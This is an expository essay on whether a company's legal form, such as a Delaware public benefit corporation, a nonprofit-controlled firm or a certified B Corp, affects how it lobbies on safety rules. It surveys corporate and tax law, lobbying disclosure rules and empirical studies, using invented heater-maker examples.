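# Does a company's legal form change how it lobbies on safety rules?

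## Legal forms, lobbying, and how a difference could be shown

A company's legal form is its type of legal entity, together with the charter terms that set whom it serves and who appoints its directors. Most large businesses are conventional corporations, whose directors answer to stockholders. A minority have a form meant to protect some further purpose, such as public health or the safe development of artificial intelligence. Governments write rules for the same purposes, and complying with them costs companies money. A company facing such a rule can accept it, ask for a stricter one or try to weaken it. Whether companies with a protective form choose differently from conventional corporations is an open question that is harder to test than it looks.

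Safety rules, broadly defined, include standards for dangerous products, pollution limits and health labels on food. Lobbying means trying to influence laws or rules, directly or through trade associations, and doesn't include campaign spending. Whether a company lobbies for or against a rule matters more for this question than how much it spends, since two firms may each spend $1 million on the same bill, one to pass it and the other to defeat it.

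### The forms

In a conventional corporation such as Walmart, the stockholders elect the board, and the directors' duties include no public purpose. Trinity Church and other Walmart stockholders wanted the board to oversee sales of products that especially endanger public safety. They had to try to get a proposal onto the stockholders' ballot, as Hart and Zingales (2017) recount in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*.

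A benefit corporation has stockholders and seeks a profit, but its directors must weigh a public benefit alongside the stockholders' returns. Maryland passed the first such law in 2010, according to *Benefit Corporation vs. B Corp* (2023) by B Lab, the nonprofit that devised the form. Delaware calls its version the public benefit corporation, or PBC, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, is one. In New York and California, the same phrase can mean a nonprofit. The model law that other states follow requires a public report every year, measured against an outside standard. Delaware requires a report only every two years, and only to stockholders, so outsiders may have no report to read.

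A nonprofit can earn a surplus, but it has no stockholders and may not distribute its profits to the people who control it. *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) gives the Sierra Club as one example. A nonprofit-controlled firm is a for-profit company in which a nonprofit, foundation or charitable trust chooses the directors or holds the votes. For example, the Carlsberg Foundation has long controlled the Danish brewer Carlsberg.

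Some companies have a mission guardian, a person or body that investors do not choose and that can override them for the sake of the mission. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, for example, can elect a majority of the company's directors and has no financial stake in it. These arrangements can be combined. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC) with a trust above it, and OpenAI's operating company is a PBC under a nonprofit. Each is an attempt at a mission lock, a legal device that makes it hard for investors or managers to abandon a company's stated purpose.

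B Corp certification is a private label, separate from the legal form of benefit corporation. B Lab grants it to companies that score at least 80 points on its assessment and commit themselves legally to considering all their stakeholders. Benefit corporations have no performance standard to meet and do not need the label, which is also open to companies with other legal forms, such as cooperatives and limited liability companies.

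The label now requires every certified company to publish a responsible lobbying policy or declare that it does not lobby, as B Lab's *GACA1.1* explains. Larger companies must also publish their main lobbying positions each year. If a trade association's positions undermine the company's own policy, B Lab's *How to report on your lobbying positions and political contributions* requires the company to set out the conflict and the point at which it would leave the association. It is less clear how much these duties restrain companies. Son (2025), in *B Lab's New Standards Impact Topic*, describes responsible lobbying as lobbying only for laws with good social and environmental outcomes, but the guidance to companies permits other lobbying that does not undermine their commitments. Under that guidance, a company could probably oppose a costly rule and keep its label.

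### Channels of influence and the records they leave

Direct lobbying is a company's own contact with legislators and officials, through employees or hired firms. Trade associations lobby for a whole industry, so a member can stay silent about a bill while its association fights it. After a law passes, an agency often has to write the detailed rules. In the United States, the agency publishes a draft and takes written comments, and a company that dislikes the final rule can sue to overturn it. Companies can also use campaign money to influence who gets elected. US corporations may not give company funds to federal candidates, but they may give to super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they act independently of candidates.

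Federal law requires US lobbyists to file quarterly reports. According to *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026) from GAO, Congress's auditor, these include the client's name, the lobbyists' names, codes for the general subject, the chambers and agencies lobbied, and the income or expenses involved. The statute, as published by Justia, also requires specific issues and, where practicable, bill numbers. It does not require lobbyists to state whether the client wants the bill to pass.

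The money figures are fairly sound. GAO estimated that lobbyists could document the income or expenses in 94 percent of reports, though it also estimated that 7 percent of the separate reports on political contributions omitted at least one reportable contribution. The disclosure thresholds leave larger gaps. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), a company that uses its own staff need not register if it spends $16,000 or less on lobbying in a quarter. An employee counts as a lobbyist only if they make more than one contact with a covered official and spend at least 20 percent of their time for the company on lobbying over three months. A trade association must name a member company in its filings only if the company contributes more than $5,000 in a quarter and actively helps plan or supervise the lobbying, so a company that only pays dues does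 not appear.

Five states (Colorado, Iowa, Nebraska, New Jersey and Wisconsin) go further and require organisations to disclose their position on each bill they lobby on. *Walking the CSR Talk in Politics*, by He, Henisz and colleagues, uses these records for 2015 to 2020, a total of 388,083 yearly declarations on 33,890 bills. But support for a bill is not always support for stricter rules, because a bill may loosen them. The researchers had to infer each bill's aim from the politics of the legislators who sponsored it, which is a rough guide.

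Organisations that enter the EU's Transparency Register also need not state their positions, though they give a yearly estimate of their lobbying costs and list the proposals they follow and the associations they belong to. GRI's *Growing global demands for more transparency on lobbying* describes this omission as common across countries that have disclosure rules. GRI, which writes voluntary standards for company reporting, recommends that companies publish their stance on each major issue and any difference between that stance and their stated policies (GRI, 2016).

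In most cases, the evidence on the direction of a company's lobbying comes from letters to legislators, comments on draft rules, court papers and public statements. This evidence is biased because companies are more willing to publish letters that make them look good and can leave unpopular lobbying to their trade associations. A company that wants to advertise its mission has more reason than most to do both, so the public record may make it look better than it is.

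### Reasons to expect a difference

The most obvious way legal form could change lobbying is through directors' duties. A board that must weigh a public benefit has legal protection if it supports a safety rule that lowers profits, and it may be obliged to consider supporting one.

Glaeser and Shleifer give an economic reason. In their model, an entrepreneur sells a product at a price P and only afterwards chooses its quality q, which no court can verify. Quality costs c(q), and each further unit costs more than the last. Skimping also hurts the entrepreneur by b for each unit of quality withheld, perhaps through a damaged reputation or a bad conscience. The owner of a for-profit firm keeps every dollar saved, and so raises quality until the next unit costs b. The head of a nonprofit can take the surplus only as perks, such as better offices or longer holidays, and values a dollar of perks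 at a fraction d of a dollar in cash. Saving money is therefore worth less to the head of a nonprofit, but skimping hurts just as much, so quality rises until the next unit costs b/d, which is more than b.

The model is about quality and doesn't include lobbying, but the same reasoning applies. Suppose that defeating a rule would save a firm $10 million, and that the person in charge would give up $7 million to avoid the harm and embarrassment of fighting it. An owner who keeps the whole $10 million fights. A nonprofit head who values perquisites at 60 cents on the dollar gains only $6 million from winning, and lets the rule stand. If each would give up only $2 million to avoid the fight, both would fight. Weak profit incentives reduce how much reluctance it takes to prevent a fight, but the person in charge must still have some.

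The argument therefore does not apply to every protective form. Stockholders of a benefit corporation may take the whole surplus, so nothing in the model weakens their incentives. A nonprofit-controlled firm falls in between, depending on how much of the profit goes to the foundation and how much to managers and outside investors. Glaeser and Shleifer add that the commitment holds only if the entrepreneur cannot convert the firm to for-profit status and keep the money. They also find that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a nonprofit, since perquisites are a poor substitute for a large fortune; the temptation to convert is thus greatest where the most money is at stake.

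Firms with different legal forms may also lobby differently because they attract different founders and staff. In the same model, under a technical condition on costs, entrepreneurs who care more about quality choose nonprofit status. People who would dislike fighting a safety rule may likewise gather in firms with a protective form. The form would then indicate a real difference in lobbying without causing it, which economists call a selection effect.

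### Reasons to expect none

Hart and Zingales give the best-known argument that a company's social purpose will not last. Suppose a company can earn $100 without polluting, or $150 while doing $60 of damage to other people. The clean choice is better for society, because it is worth $100 and the dirty one is worth $90. A stockholder who weighs damage to others at least five-sixths as heavily as a personal loss would vote for it. Then a bidder who cares only about money offers $120 for the whole company and says that anyone who holds out will later receive $110. Each small stockholder thinks their own decision will not settle the outcome, feels no responsibility for it, and sells. The bidder makes the company dirty and gains $30. Nobody can profit by buying a dirty company and cleaning it up, because they would have to pay $150 for a company that would then earn $100. Hart and Zingales call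 the result "amoral drift".

They are careful not to overstate the drift today. Delaware courts have made the two-price offer difficult, and the "poison pill", a defence that makes a hostile purchase ruinously expensive, in effect forces a bidder to win a stockholder vote. In their view, some drift remains because boards and asset managers mistakenly believe the law obliges them to maximise market value. They doubt that benefit corporations will fix this, since courts rarely second-guess directors. They are more interested in having a foundation hold a large block of shares, as at Carlsberg.

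Drift has an implication for lobbying that Hart and Zingales do not draw. If a law forbids the dirty method, the $150 is no longer available and the bidder has nothing to gain. A company therefore has a selfish reason to want the law while it is still clean and to oppose it once it has drifted.

Hart and Zingales conclude that stockholders may be more willing to vote for clean production as competition grows, although competition is the usual explanation for why good intentions fail. Suppose a product costs $6 to make by the dirty method and $8 by the clean one. At a market price of $9, a company that goes clean gives up $2 a unit. If competition drives the price down to $7, the clean company would do better to close, but it gives up only the $1 a unit that the dirty method would have earned. Hart and Zingales concede that managers and workers who want the company to survive would favor the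 dirty method. Going clean is harder with only two competitors, because the clean firm may lose the whole market to the dirty one and the damage happens anyway. A rule that binds both firms would remove that dilemma, so a mission-minded company might copy its rivals' conduct and still lobby for a law against it.

Dependence on investors is harder to escape. Protective legal forms mostly guard against stockholders, but *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that the threat to AI companies comes as much from employees and suppliers who hold large stakes in future profits. Its main example is OpenAI, where staff and Microsoft secured the chief executive's return after the nonprofit's board dismissed him. Employees and suppliers with such stakes would lose money from a costly rule whatever the company's charter contains.

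Glaeser, in *The Governance of Not-for-Profit Firms*, observes that the boards of pure nonprofits are rarely responsible to anyone outside, and that these organizations often come to resemble cooperatives run for their elite workers. A hospital run this way would presumably judge a rule by its effect on senior doctors. The difference between nonprofits and ordinary companies may also narrow because stockholders of ordinary companies sometimes push for actions that may reduce market value, as Hart and Zingales note in *The New Corporate Governance*.

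### Telling form apart from cost and character

Theory doesn't settle whether legal form changes lobbying, so the answer has to come from cases. The first step is to find firms with different legal forms that faced the same rule at about the same time, and the next is to establish which way each one lobbied. If they lobbied differently, the first alternative explanation to check is commercial exposure, meaning how much the rule would cost or benefit each firm whatever its form. The second is selection, since founders who chose a protective form might have lobbied the same way without it.

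A company that supports a safety rule because it would profit from it can easily appear to be acting on principle. In an invented example, Alder is a benefit corporation and Birch a conventional one, and each sells a million electric heaters a year. A proposed rule would require a cut-off switch that costs $4. Alder already fits the switch to 900,000 of its heaters, so the rule would cost it $400,000. Birch fits none and would pay $4 million. The rule would also let every maker charge $2 more per heater, which would bring each firm $2 million. Alder would therefore gain $1.6 million and Birch would lose $2 million. Alder testifies for the rule, citing its charter, and Birch testifies against it. If their legal forms were swapped, each firm would still have the same financial reason to testify as it did.

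The case would be far stronger if Alder fitted no switches, stood to lose more than Birch, and still supported the rule. A firm that backs a rule that costs it more than it costs its rivals is acting against its commercial interest, at least in the short run. Selection could still explain the support, because Alder's founder may want to prevent house fires regardless of the company's legal form.

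The effect of legal form is easier to isolate when a company changes its form. If Alder became a conventional corporation but kept the same founder, heaters and costs, and then began opposing the rule, the change of form would be the most likely cause. Real conversions rarely isolate the form this well, because a company usually changes its form when it needs new investors, who bring their own views.

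## What the law of each form says about lobbying

Company law contains almost nothing about lobbying, whichever form a company takes. Delaware's rules for public benefit corporations (PBCs) matter most here because they govern both Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company. Their eight short sections do not contain the words "lobbying", "legislation" or "political". The PBC form could therefore affect a company's lobbying only through directors' general duties, the reports they give stockholders and the threat of a lawsuit.

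### Delaware's statute

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter adds a few requirements to ordinary corporation law, which otherwise still applies. A PBC must name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. This can be almost any positive effect, or reduction of a negative effect, on people or interests other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders, including medical, artistic, religious and technological effects. Most states with benefit corporations also require a general benefit to society and the environment. In 2015, Delaware was one of three such states that did not, according to *The hijacking of a new corporate form* (Collins and Kahn, 2016). A Delaware PBC can therefore name children's literacy as its benefit without promising anything specific about pollution.

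Under Section 365, the directors' main duty is to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the benefit named in the charter. Because of the second, the literacy company must still consider people downstream of its printing works. The section doesn't assign weights to the three, so a board may put stockholders first on one decision and the public first on the next.

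The same section also protects directors. The public benefit gives nobody outside the company a claim on them. A director meets the duty if the decision is informed and disinterested and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock does not by itself count as a conflict of interest. Two other provisions let a company excuse its directors from paying damages and cover their legal costs. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a failure to balance by a director without a conflict does not count as bad faith or disloyalty under those provisions. Directors who get the balance wrong will therefore rarely have to pay out of their own money.

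The statement that stockholders receive every two years covers the interests of those the company affects as well as the named benefit. It must give the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of success. The board chooses the objectives and standards, so if it sets no objective for lobbying, the statement can leave lobbying out, even when the company has spent the two years lobbying against a law that would advance its named benefit. A charter or bylaw can require more frequent statements, publication or the use of an outside standard.

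Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and only if they together hold at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a company listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million if that is less. They would need a $10 million stake in a private PBC worth $500 million, but only a $2 million stake in a listed PBC worth $5 billion. Open Casebook notes that ordinary corporations have no such minimum for derivative suits, in which a stockholder sues on the company's behalf. The balancing duty is therefore harder to enforce than the duties a PBC shares with ordinary corporations.

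William Clark, a lawyer who helped draft the model benefit corporation law, told Collins and Kahn why it doesn't let groups such as employees, unions and the Sierra Club sue. If they could, he said, "no one would ever do this". He also argued that investors who had chosen a benefit corporation would be more willing than ordinary stockholders to act when something went wrong. Collins and Kahn are less hopeful. They conclude that the form takes no power away from directors or stockholders and gives both more room to pursue their own aims, including political ones.

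Delaware has made it easier for a public benefit corporation (PBC) to give up that status. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) set special voting requirements in section 363 for certain charter amendments and mergers, but the state has since removed them. A PBC can now drop its public benefit through an ordinary charter amendment, which the board proposes and holders of a majority of the voting shares approve, unless the charter sets a higher threshold. The default form therefore gives the company's mission weak protection, because the investors it is supposed to restrain can vote to abandon it.

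### A campaign against a safety rule

Suppose Alder, the invented heater maker, is a Delaware PBC whose charter names preventing house fires as its public benefit. This time it makes a million heaters a year, none with a cut-off switch. The proposed rule would cost it $4 million a year, and it would recover $2 million of that through higher prices. The board hears from its engineers and lawyers, then votes to spend $500,000 on lobbyists and advertisements against the rule.

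Families who have lost homes to heater fires cannot challenge the vote, because the directors owe them no duty under the charter's public benefit. Neither can Alder's customers or employees, unless they own stock. The PBC statute gives public officials no special role either, though a company can agree to give them one, as OpenAI did with two attorneys general. Only stockholders with at least 2 percent can sue. If the rule passes, a 2 percent holder's share of the loss is $40,000 a year, so the people who can sue mostly stand to gain from the campaign.

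A stockholder who sued anyway would have several possible grounds:

- **Failure to balance.** Alder's directors could answer that the switch is unreliable, or that $4 million would prevent more fires if the company spent it on better wiring. The court would not have to agree. It would ask whether the directors were informed and disinterested, and whether the decision was beyond anything a sensible person would approve. Almost any safety rule has some respectable argument against it, so this claim would very probably fail.
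- **A conflict of interest.** If a director also owned a firm making the old thermostats that the rule would drive off the market, the statutory protection would not cover that director's vote. This is the stockholder's best chance, but it depends on an unusual fact and would work equally well against a conventional corporation.
- **Waste.** Delaware courts reserve this for deals so one-sided that no reasonable person would make them. Half a million dollars to avoid losing $2 million a year is nowhere near that.

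Courts have been just as reluctant to interfere in the politics of conventional corporations. Bebchuk and Jackson (2010) write in *Corporate Political Speech* that, under existing law, a decision to engage in political speech falls under the same rules as any business decision, which give directors and executives "virtually plenary authority". A close precedent for Alder is *Marsili v. Pacific Gas and Electric*, a 1975 California appeal. Three stockholders had sued over the utility's gift of $10,000 to a group campaigning against a San Francisco ballot measure, according to Justice Kane's opinion. The court expressly deferred to the directors' business judgment, according to the National Law Review.

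The best recent Delaware example involves Disney. The company first took no public position on a Florida bill restricting lessons about sexual orientation and gender identity, then opposed it after employees protested. Florida's legislature responded by voting to dissolve the special district through which Disney governed the land around its resort. A stockholder asked for internal records to investigate whether the directors had put their own beliefs ahead of their duties. In *Kenneth T. Simeone v. The Walt Disney Company*, Vice Chancellor Will (2023) denied the request and called speaking or staying silent on public policy "an ordinary business decision".

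The stockholder in that case needed only a credible basis for suspecting wrongdoing, which Will describes as the lowest standard of proof in Delaware law. Someone who cannot meet it has little hope of winning a full trial. The court had other grounds for its ruling, including that the purposes in the request were those of the stockholder's lawyers. It also gave weight to the special meeting that Disney's board held before the company spoke out. A chief executive who committed a company to a campaign without consulting the board would be in a weaker legal position, so Alder's directors were wise to meet first.

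These protections apply whichever side the board takes. If Alder's directors had voted to support the rule and accept the $2 million loss, a stockholder who objected would have faced the same obstacles. A PBC's board can defend such a vote on the public benefit alone. A conventional board has to connect it to stockholders' long-term value, but that is seldom difficult. Disney's directors, for example, could reasonably think that keeping the goodwill of their staff was good for the business. The PBC form therefore makes it somewhat safer for a board to back a costly rule if it wants to, but puts very little legal pressure on it to do so.

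### Charities and the companies they own

Tax law, unlike company law, addresses lobbying. It limits how much charities exempt under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code may spend on it. This affects nonprofit hospitals and the nonprofits and foundations that own companies. The limits cover attempts to influence legislation, so a charity's comments on an agency's draft rule do not count towards them.

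The default test is that lobbying may not be a substantial part of what a charity does, and it sets no dollar figure. A charity that fails it can lose its exemption. It then owes a tax of 5 percent of its lobbying spending for that year, and managers who knowingly approved the spending may owe another 5 percent, as the IRS explains. Most charities can choose a numerical test instead. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives the current limits:

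| Charity's yearly spending on its exempt purposes | Lobbying allowed in the year |
|---|---|
| Up to $500,000 | 20% of that spending |
| $500,000 to $1 million | $100,000 plus 15% of the amount over $500,000 |
| $1 million to $1.5 million | $175,000 plus 10% of the amount over $1 million |
| $1.5 million to $17 million | $225,000 plus 5% of the amount over $1.5 million |
| Over $17 million | $1 million |

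A charity that spends $10 million a year may spend up to $650,000 of it on lobbying. No more than a quarter of that allowance, or $162,500, may go to grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to press legislators, according to Political Law Briefing (2026). A charity that exceeds its total allowance pays a 25 percent tax on the excess, and one that lobbies excessively over four years may lose its tax exemption. The allowance is capped at $1 million, which is only 0.02 percent of spending for a hospital group that spends $5 billion. Such a group may prefer the vaguer default test, under which a few million dollars might still count as insubstantial.

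Private foundations, which usually get their money from one family or company, have stricter rules. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, they cannot choose the numerical test, and any lobbying expenditure exposes them to a tax. According to the Joint Committee on Taxation (2022), which advises Congress on tax, no 501(c)(3) organisation may support or oppose candidates, and there is no dollar allowance for doing so.

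None of this normally restricts a company that a charity owns. A for-profit subsidiary pays tax on its own income and has no exemption to lose. If it runs a real business and is not simply an arm of its parent, its lobbying is not attributed to the charity. The charity would have a problem if it paid for the lobbying or used the subsidiary as a channel for its own campaign. If it does neither, the subsidiary could spend $20 million to defeat a safety bill, even though the $10 million charity could spend at most $650,000 supporting it. Tax law does not prevent this, so a charity that wants to stop it has to use its power over the subsidiary's board.

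The limits also do not cover a separate 501(c)(4) social welfare organisation. These groups may lobby without limit and may do campaign work as long as it is not their primary activity, according to the Congressional Research Service (2010). They can owe tax on some political spending, but only on the lesser of that spending and their net investment income, so a group with few investments pays little. Executives may also spend their own money. If the president of a charity's subsidiary gives $10 million of their own money to a super PAC, the gift uses none of the charity's funds, even if people in Washington associate it with the company.

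### What charters and investors reveal

A company can write a stronger commitment into its charter than the statute requires. Anthropic, for example, has a special class of shares for its trust. The study *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* tests how often listed companies do this. It covers all nineteen PBCs that are or were publicly traded, excluding SPACs (shell companies that raise money to buy a private business). It matches each PBC with twenty conventional corporations that are of similar size, from the same state and listed for as long, and draws on more than 300 charters.

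The study concludes that the statutory defaults have serious weaknesses as a way of committing a company to its purpose, and that charters repair them unevenly. Some of the PBCs had added several provisions to reinforce their commitment, some had added none, and most were somewhere in between. Companies whose law firms had more relevant experience tended to have stronger terms. The study gives this as a reason for regulators to wait, since practice may improve as lawyers learn. But founders who want a strong commitment may also seek out experienced lawyers, and nineteen companies are too few to separate the two explanations. The study compares charters and does not measure lobbying, but it does give a reason not to treat PBCs as a single group, since two of them may have made very different commitments.

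Investors' behaviour gives a hint of how much the form costs them. *The Future or Fancy* (Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon, 2020) covers every Delaware PBC that received early-stage investment between 2013 and 2019, including the shoe maker Allbirds and the insurer Lemonade. Together, the 295 companies had raised more than $2.5 billion, an average of roughly $8.5 million each. Much of the money came from ordinary venture capital firms, which answer to profit-seeking investors of their own. These firms invested at about the same stages as in other start-ups, though in slightly smaller amounts.

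Most of the PBCs were in consumer industries, and these raised more on average than the rest. Dorff and colleagues see some support here for the charge of "purpose-washing", or adopting the form for its public relations value, but they also consider other explanations. They suspect that PBC status was secondary for most investors. If venture capitalists had expected the form to make companies support expensive regulation, they would presumably have demanded better terms or stayed away. The slightly smaller investments could reflect some of that worry, but they could just as easily reflect the kinds of businesses that become PBCs. The consumer focus also complicates any comparison of lobbying, because a company that sells shoes to environmentally conscious customers has a commercial reason to back environmental rules whatever its charter contains.

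### Rules aimed at lobbying itself

Rules on lobbying can come from outside company law, and the newest are B Lab's. Son notes that B Lab's earlier requirement on government affairs applied only to multinationals above a $5 billion threshold. Now every certified company that lobbies must have a lobbying policy. According to B Lab, the company's highest governing body must approve the policy, which must identify who is accountable for it and give workers, customers and affected communities a way to complain. B Lab's *Responsible Influence* (2025) explains that smaller companies must also publish their positions and political contributions, but have until their third year to start.

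B Lab asks companies to publish only their "material" positions, which include any that relate to B Lab's standards or to issues the company has identified as important to its business. They also include positions taken through a trade association in which the company has a significant role, such as a seat on the governing body or funding beyond its ordinary dues. Publishing these positions would provide some of the information missing from federal filings about which side a company took.

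B Lab's *Baseline Requirements* also bars a company from gaining or keeping certification if it directly lobbies against its stated purpose of creating a positive impact. If Alder were certified, its campaign would put the certification at risk, because preventing fires is the purpose in its charter. Opposing a rule on packaging waste would be less clearly prohibited. Because the ban covers only direct lobbying, Alder could probably stay certified if its trade association ran the campaign and Alder made the disclosures that B Lab requires about such conflicts. Independent auditors make the decision, and the most they can do is withhold certification. But unlike Delaware's statute, certification would require Alder to put its position on the public record and would give people who own no stock somewhere to complain.

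Columbia Law School's *Shareholders Should Have Final Say on Corporate Political Spending* reports that Bebchuk and Jackson want to change company law instead. They want stockholders to vote on a company's political budget and to be able to pass binding resolutions on how the company uses it. They also want independent directors, not executives, to oversee political decisions. They argue that political spending can matter to stockholders far out of proportion to its cost. For example, a chief executive might spend a trivial sum on an advertisement that attaches the company's name to a view most stockholders detest. Torres-Spelliscy testified to Congress that British law has required stockholders to approve corporate political spending since 2000.

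These proposals are meant to protect stockholders from managers, not to protect a mission from stockholders. Alder's investors would save $2 million a year if the rule failed, so many of them would approve spending $500,000 to fight it. A vote would help the mission only if enough of them cared about preventing fires, as Hart and Zingales think some stockholders would. In a company whose board was more committed to the mission than its investors were, a vote could even do harm, because the investors could refuse to fund a campaign in favour of the rule.

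Another of Bebchuk and Jackson's ideas would suit a PBC better. They suggest that lawmakers could protect minority stockholders from political spending they oppose, and think such rules would probably be constitutional if the minority were large enough. If the threshold were 20 percent and Alder's founder and early backers together held 25 percent, they could stop the campaign without having to persuade a court that the directors had acted absurdly. The same rule would let a profit-minded minority block spending in favour of the switch.

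Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, proposes stricter rules in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (2025). He would allow corporate political spending only under a plan approved by a supermajority of stockholders, and would ban gifts to partisan committees. Boards would also have to determine that the recipients of any corporate donation held views consistent with the company's stated ethical values. He complains that many companies advertise climate targets while they lobby and spend to block action on climate change.

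The last of those rules would add most to the PBC form, because a PBC already has a stated purpose to check donations against. Before giving money to a group that opposed the switch, Alder's directors would have to record a finding that the group's views fitted a charter about preventing fires. That finding would be harder to defend than a general claim to have balanced everyone's interests. But the check applies only to donations, so Alder could still send its own lobbyists to argue against the switch.

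## Large-sample studies of whether companies lobby as their public commitments suggest

The most useful study for this question would match a large group of benefit corporations with conventional corporations of similar size in the same industries and compare the positions they took on the same rules. Searches found no such study of either benefit corporations or certified B Corps. The searches may have missed one, but there is little research on these companies in general. In *Mission Possible?*, a thesis on how benefit corporations raise money and account for themselves, Cianos counts only a handful of empirical studies of B Corps and even fewer of benefit corporations.

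The gap has practical causes. Federal lobbying filings don't state which side a client took, many small companies fall below the disclosure thresholds, and *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* found only nineteen listed PBCs. B Lab's new rules may eventually help, because certified companies that lobby will have to disclose what they spend, whom they engage and what issues they advance. Conventional corporations have no matching duty, so researchers would still lack comparable data on them.

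The closest evidence so far comes from a survey of social enterprises and from studies of companies' pledges, public statements and environmental records. Only the survey deals with legal form.

### Legal form among social enterprises

Social enterprises use business activities to pursue a social purpose. In *The Political Side of Social Enterprises*, Mair and Rathert (2025) analysed a 2015 survey of 718 of them in seven European countries. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, each had a stated social mission, at least one full-time worker and business activities that brought in at least 5 percent of its revenue. Of these enterprises, 62 percent said they tried to influence government or legislators, and 76 percent said they tried to change public attitudes. Those with for-profit legal status were less likely to do such work, as were those that competed with ordinary businesses.

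This is some evidence that legal form goes together with political activity, but the published summaries don't separate advocacy for stricter rules from advocacy against them. A nonprofit nursery that fought a costly staffing rule would count as an advocate, just like one that campaigned for it. Some of the advocacy may also have been about public budgets. Enterprises were more likely to advocate when public spending in their field fell, and according to the Journal of Management Studies, income from government also encouraged advocacy. The survey included no ordinary companies, and the founders had chosen their own legal forms.

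### Global Compact signatories and EU law

The UN Global Compact is a voluntary programme whose members promise to follow principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. Joining is easy and the programme does little to monitor its members, so membership is a much weaker commitment than a charter. *Soft Law Engagements and Hard Law Preferences* examines whether member companies take different positions on EU law from non-members.

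The study draws on 2012 interviews with European Commission officials responsible for 70 legislative proposals from 2008 to 2010. The officials identified the organisations that had lobbied on each proposal and rated their support for EU regulation from 0 (least) to 100 (most). The researchers checked these ratings against 251 position papers. The proposals ranged from fruit juice labels to the classification of hazardous chemicals, and many did not concern safety in the narrow sense. Individual companies accounted for 224 of the 1,043 lobbying efforts that the officials described.

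| Group | Mean position | Median position |
|---|---|---|
| Global Compact signatories | 60 | 78 |
| Other companies | 39 | 8 |
| Industry associations | 39 | 18 |
| Non-business groups | 71 | 100 |

Signatories asked for considerably more regulation than other companies, though less than non-business groups such as citizens' organisations. The two groups of companies differed by 21 points in their means and 70 in their medians. The difference in means is the better guide because positions clustered at the ends of the scale, where a few companies can move a median a long way. Signatories were slightly less ambitious on average than the Commission, whose mean position was 68. The differences between groups remained in a regression that controlled for press coverage, the amount of conflict over each issue and the lobbyists' technical knowledge.

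The gap looked wider on social and environmental proposals, where the median signatory wanted the maximum change and the median non-signatory wanted none. But the regressions gave only weak support for a difference between policy areas. Across all the models, that difference was significant only for industry associations.

The study's main strength is that it relies on interviews with the officials who drafted the proposals. Companies seldom publish their positions when they are trying to block a law, but these officials are likely to hear from them. However, the officials were recalling events from two to four years earlier, and the researchers lost 54 of the 124 proposals in their sample because officials refused an interview or gave too little information.

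A more serious problem is that the two groups of companies had different mixes of industries. Lobbying by signatories came most often from electricity and finance companies, and lobbying by non-signatories from wholesale and finance companies. An electricity company and a wholesaler can face very different costs from the same climate rule. The study found no sign that industry or home country explained the gap, but it divided industries into only two broad groups and left these checks out of the main regression. It also did not control for company size, which could matter because the scale measures support for EU regulation in particular, and a large multinational may prefer one EU rule to 27 national ones even when the EU rule is strict.

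Some companies with good social records also say openly that strict rules suit them. The study cites earlier research by Gjølberg, in which managers at such companies in the Nordic countries said they would "most likely already comply" with future requirements. Alder, the invented heater maker, was in the same position when it already fitted the switch to most of its heaters.

Grouping companies by whether they reported under GRI's standards gave much the same results. Membership of the Global Compact may therefore matter little in itself. Both schemes could be attracting companies that already favoured more regulation, or that had less to fear from it. The study does not claim that joining changed any company's position.

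### What companies write and how they lobby

He and colleagues got a less encouraging result from their records of the five US states that require lobbyists to disclose positions. They measured environmental and social terms in the annual shareholder reports of 238 large listed companies, as a share of the terms on a range of management topics. They then tested whether a company took more positions in favour of a cause in years when it wrote more about that cause.

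On the environment, the researchers found no relationship between what companies said and how they lobbied. On social issues, more talk about a cause went with less lobbying support for it, but only when the researchers counted "undecided" positions as opposition. That choice matters a great deal because undecided positions were the most common. On bills about carbon emissions, for example, the companies registered 67 positions in support, 72 in opposition and 399 undecided. Professional lobbyists told the researchers that "undecided" usually means soft opposition, such as raising concerns to slow a bill down. When Colorado considered higher registration fees for electric vehicles in 2020, Tesla opposed the bill and Rivian, another electric vehicle maker, registered as undecided. But a company that only wanted to follow a bill might also register as undecided, and the researchers would then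 count it as an opponent.

Word counts are a rough measure of commitment as well. A chemical maker may mention emissions in its annual report because new limits threaten its profits, and there is no reason to expect it to support them. Companies may even use their reports as part of their lobbying. *Corporate Lobbying and ESG Reports*, which covers US companies from 1999 to 2017, found that companies put slightly more numbers into their environmental, social and governance reports when they lobbied. The increase was 0.04 percentage points, against an average of 4.6 percent of the text, and the study does not treat it as proof of causation.

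Another difficulty is that the social category of bills covered consumer finance and access to health care as well as health and safety. One bill that He and colleagues give as an example would have had Iowa officials check whether people claiming unemployment benefits were looking for work. A company's record on such bills is weak evidence of how it would respond to a costly safety standard.

Their most relevant result for legal form concerns boards. They scored each company on six public policies for overseeing its political activity, such as regular review by the board. Between 92 and 100 of the companies had that board review policy in any given year. Companies with more of the six policies lobbied more in line with their statements. Among these companies, more environmental talk went with more support for environmental causes, and more social talk went with more support for social causes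 and less opposition to them. Oversight on its own had no detectable relationship with the side a company took.

Board oversight thus seems to be associated with consistency, not with support for stricter rules in general. A company can also become consistent by saying less about a cause it doesn't want to support. A benefit corporation is less able to do that, because its charter is harder to rewrite than its annual report. If its board insisted on consistency, its lobbying would probably have to change. Applying the result to benefit corporations in this way is speculative. The researchers note that something else, such as pressure from activist shareholders, could have produced both the oversight and the consistency. They also tested many combinations of statements, oversight and board backgrounds, so chance may account for some of the relationships they found.

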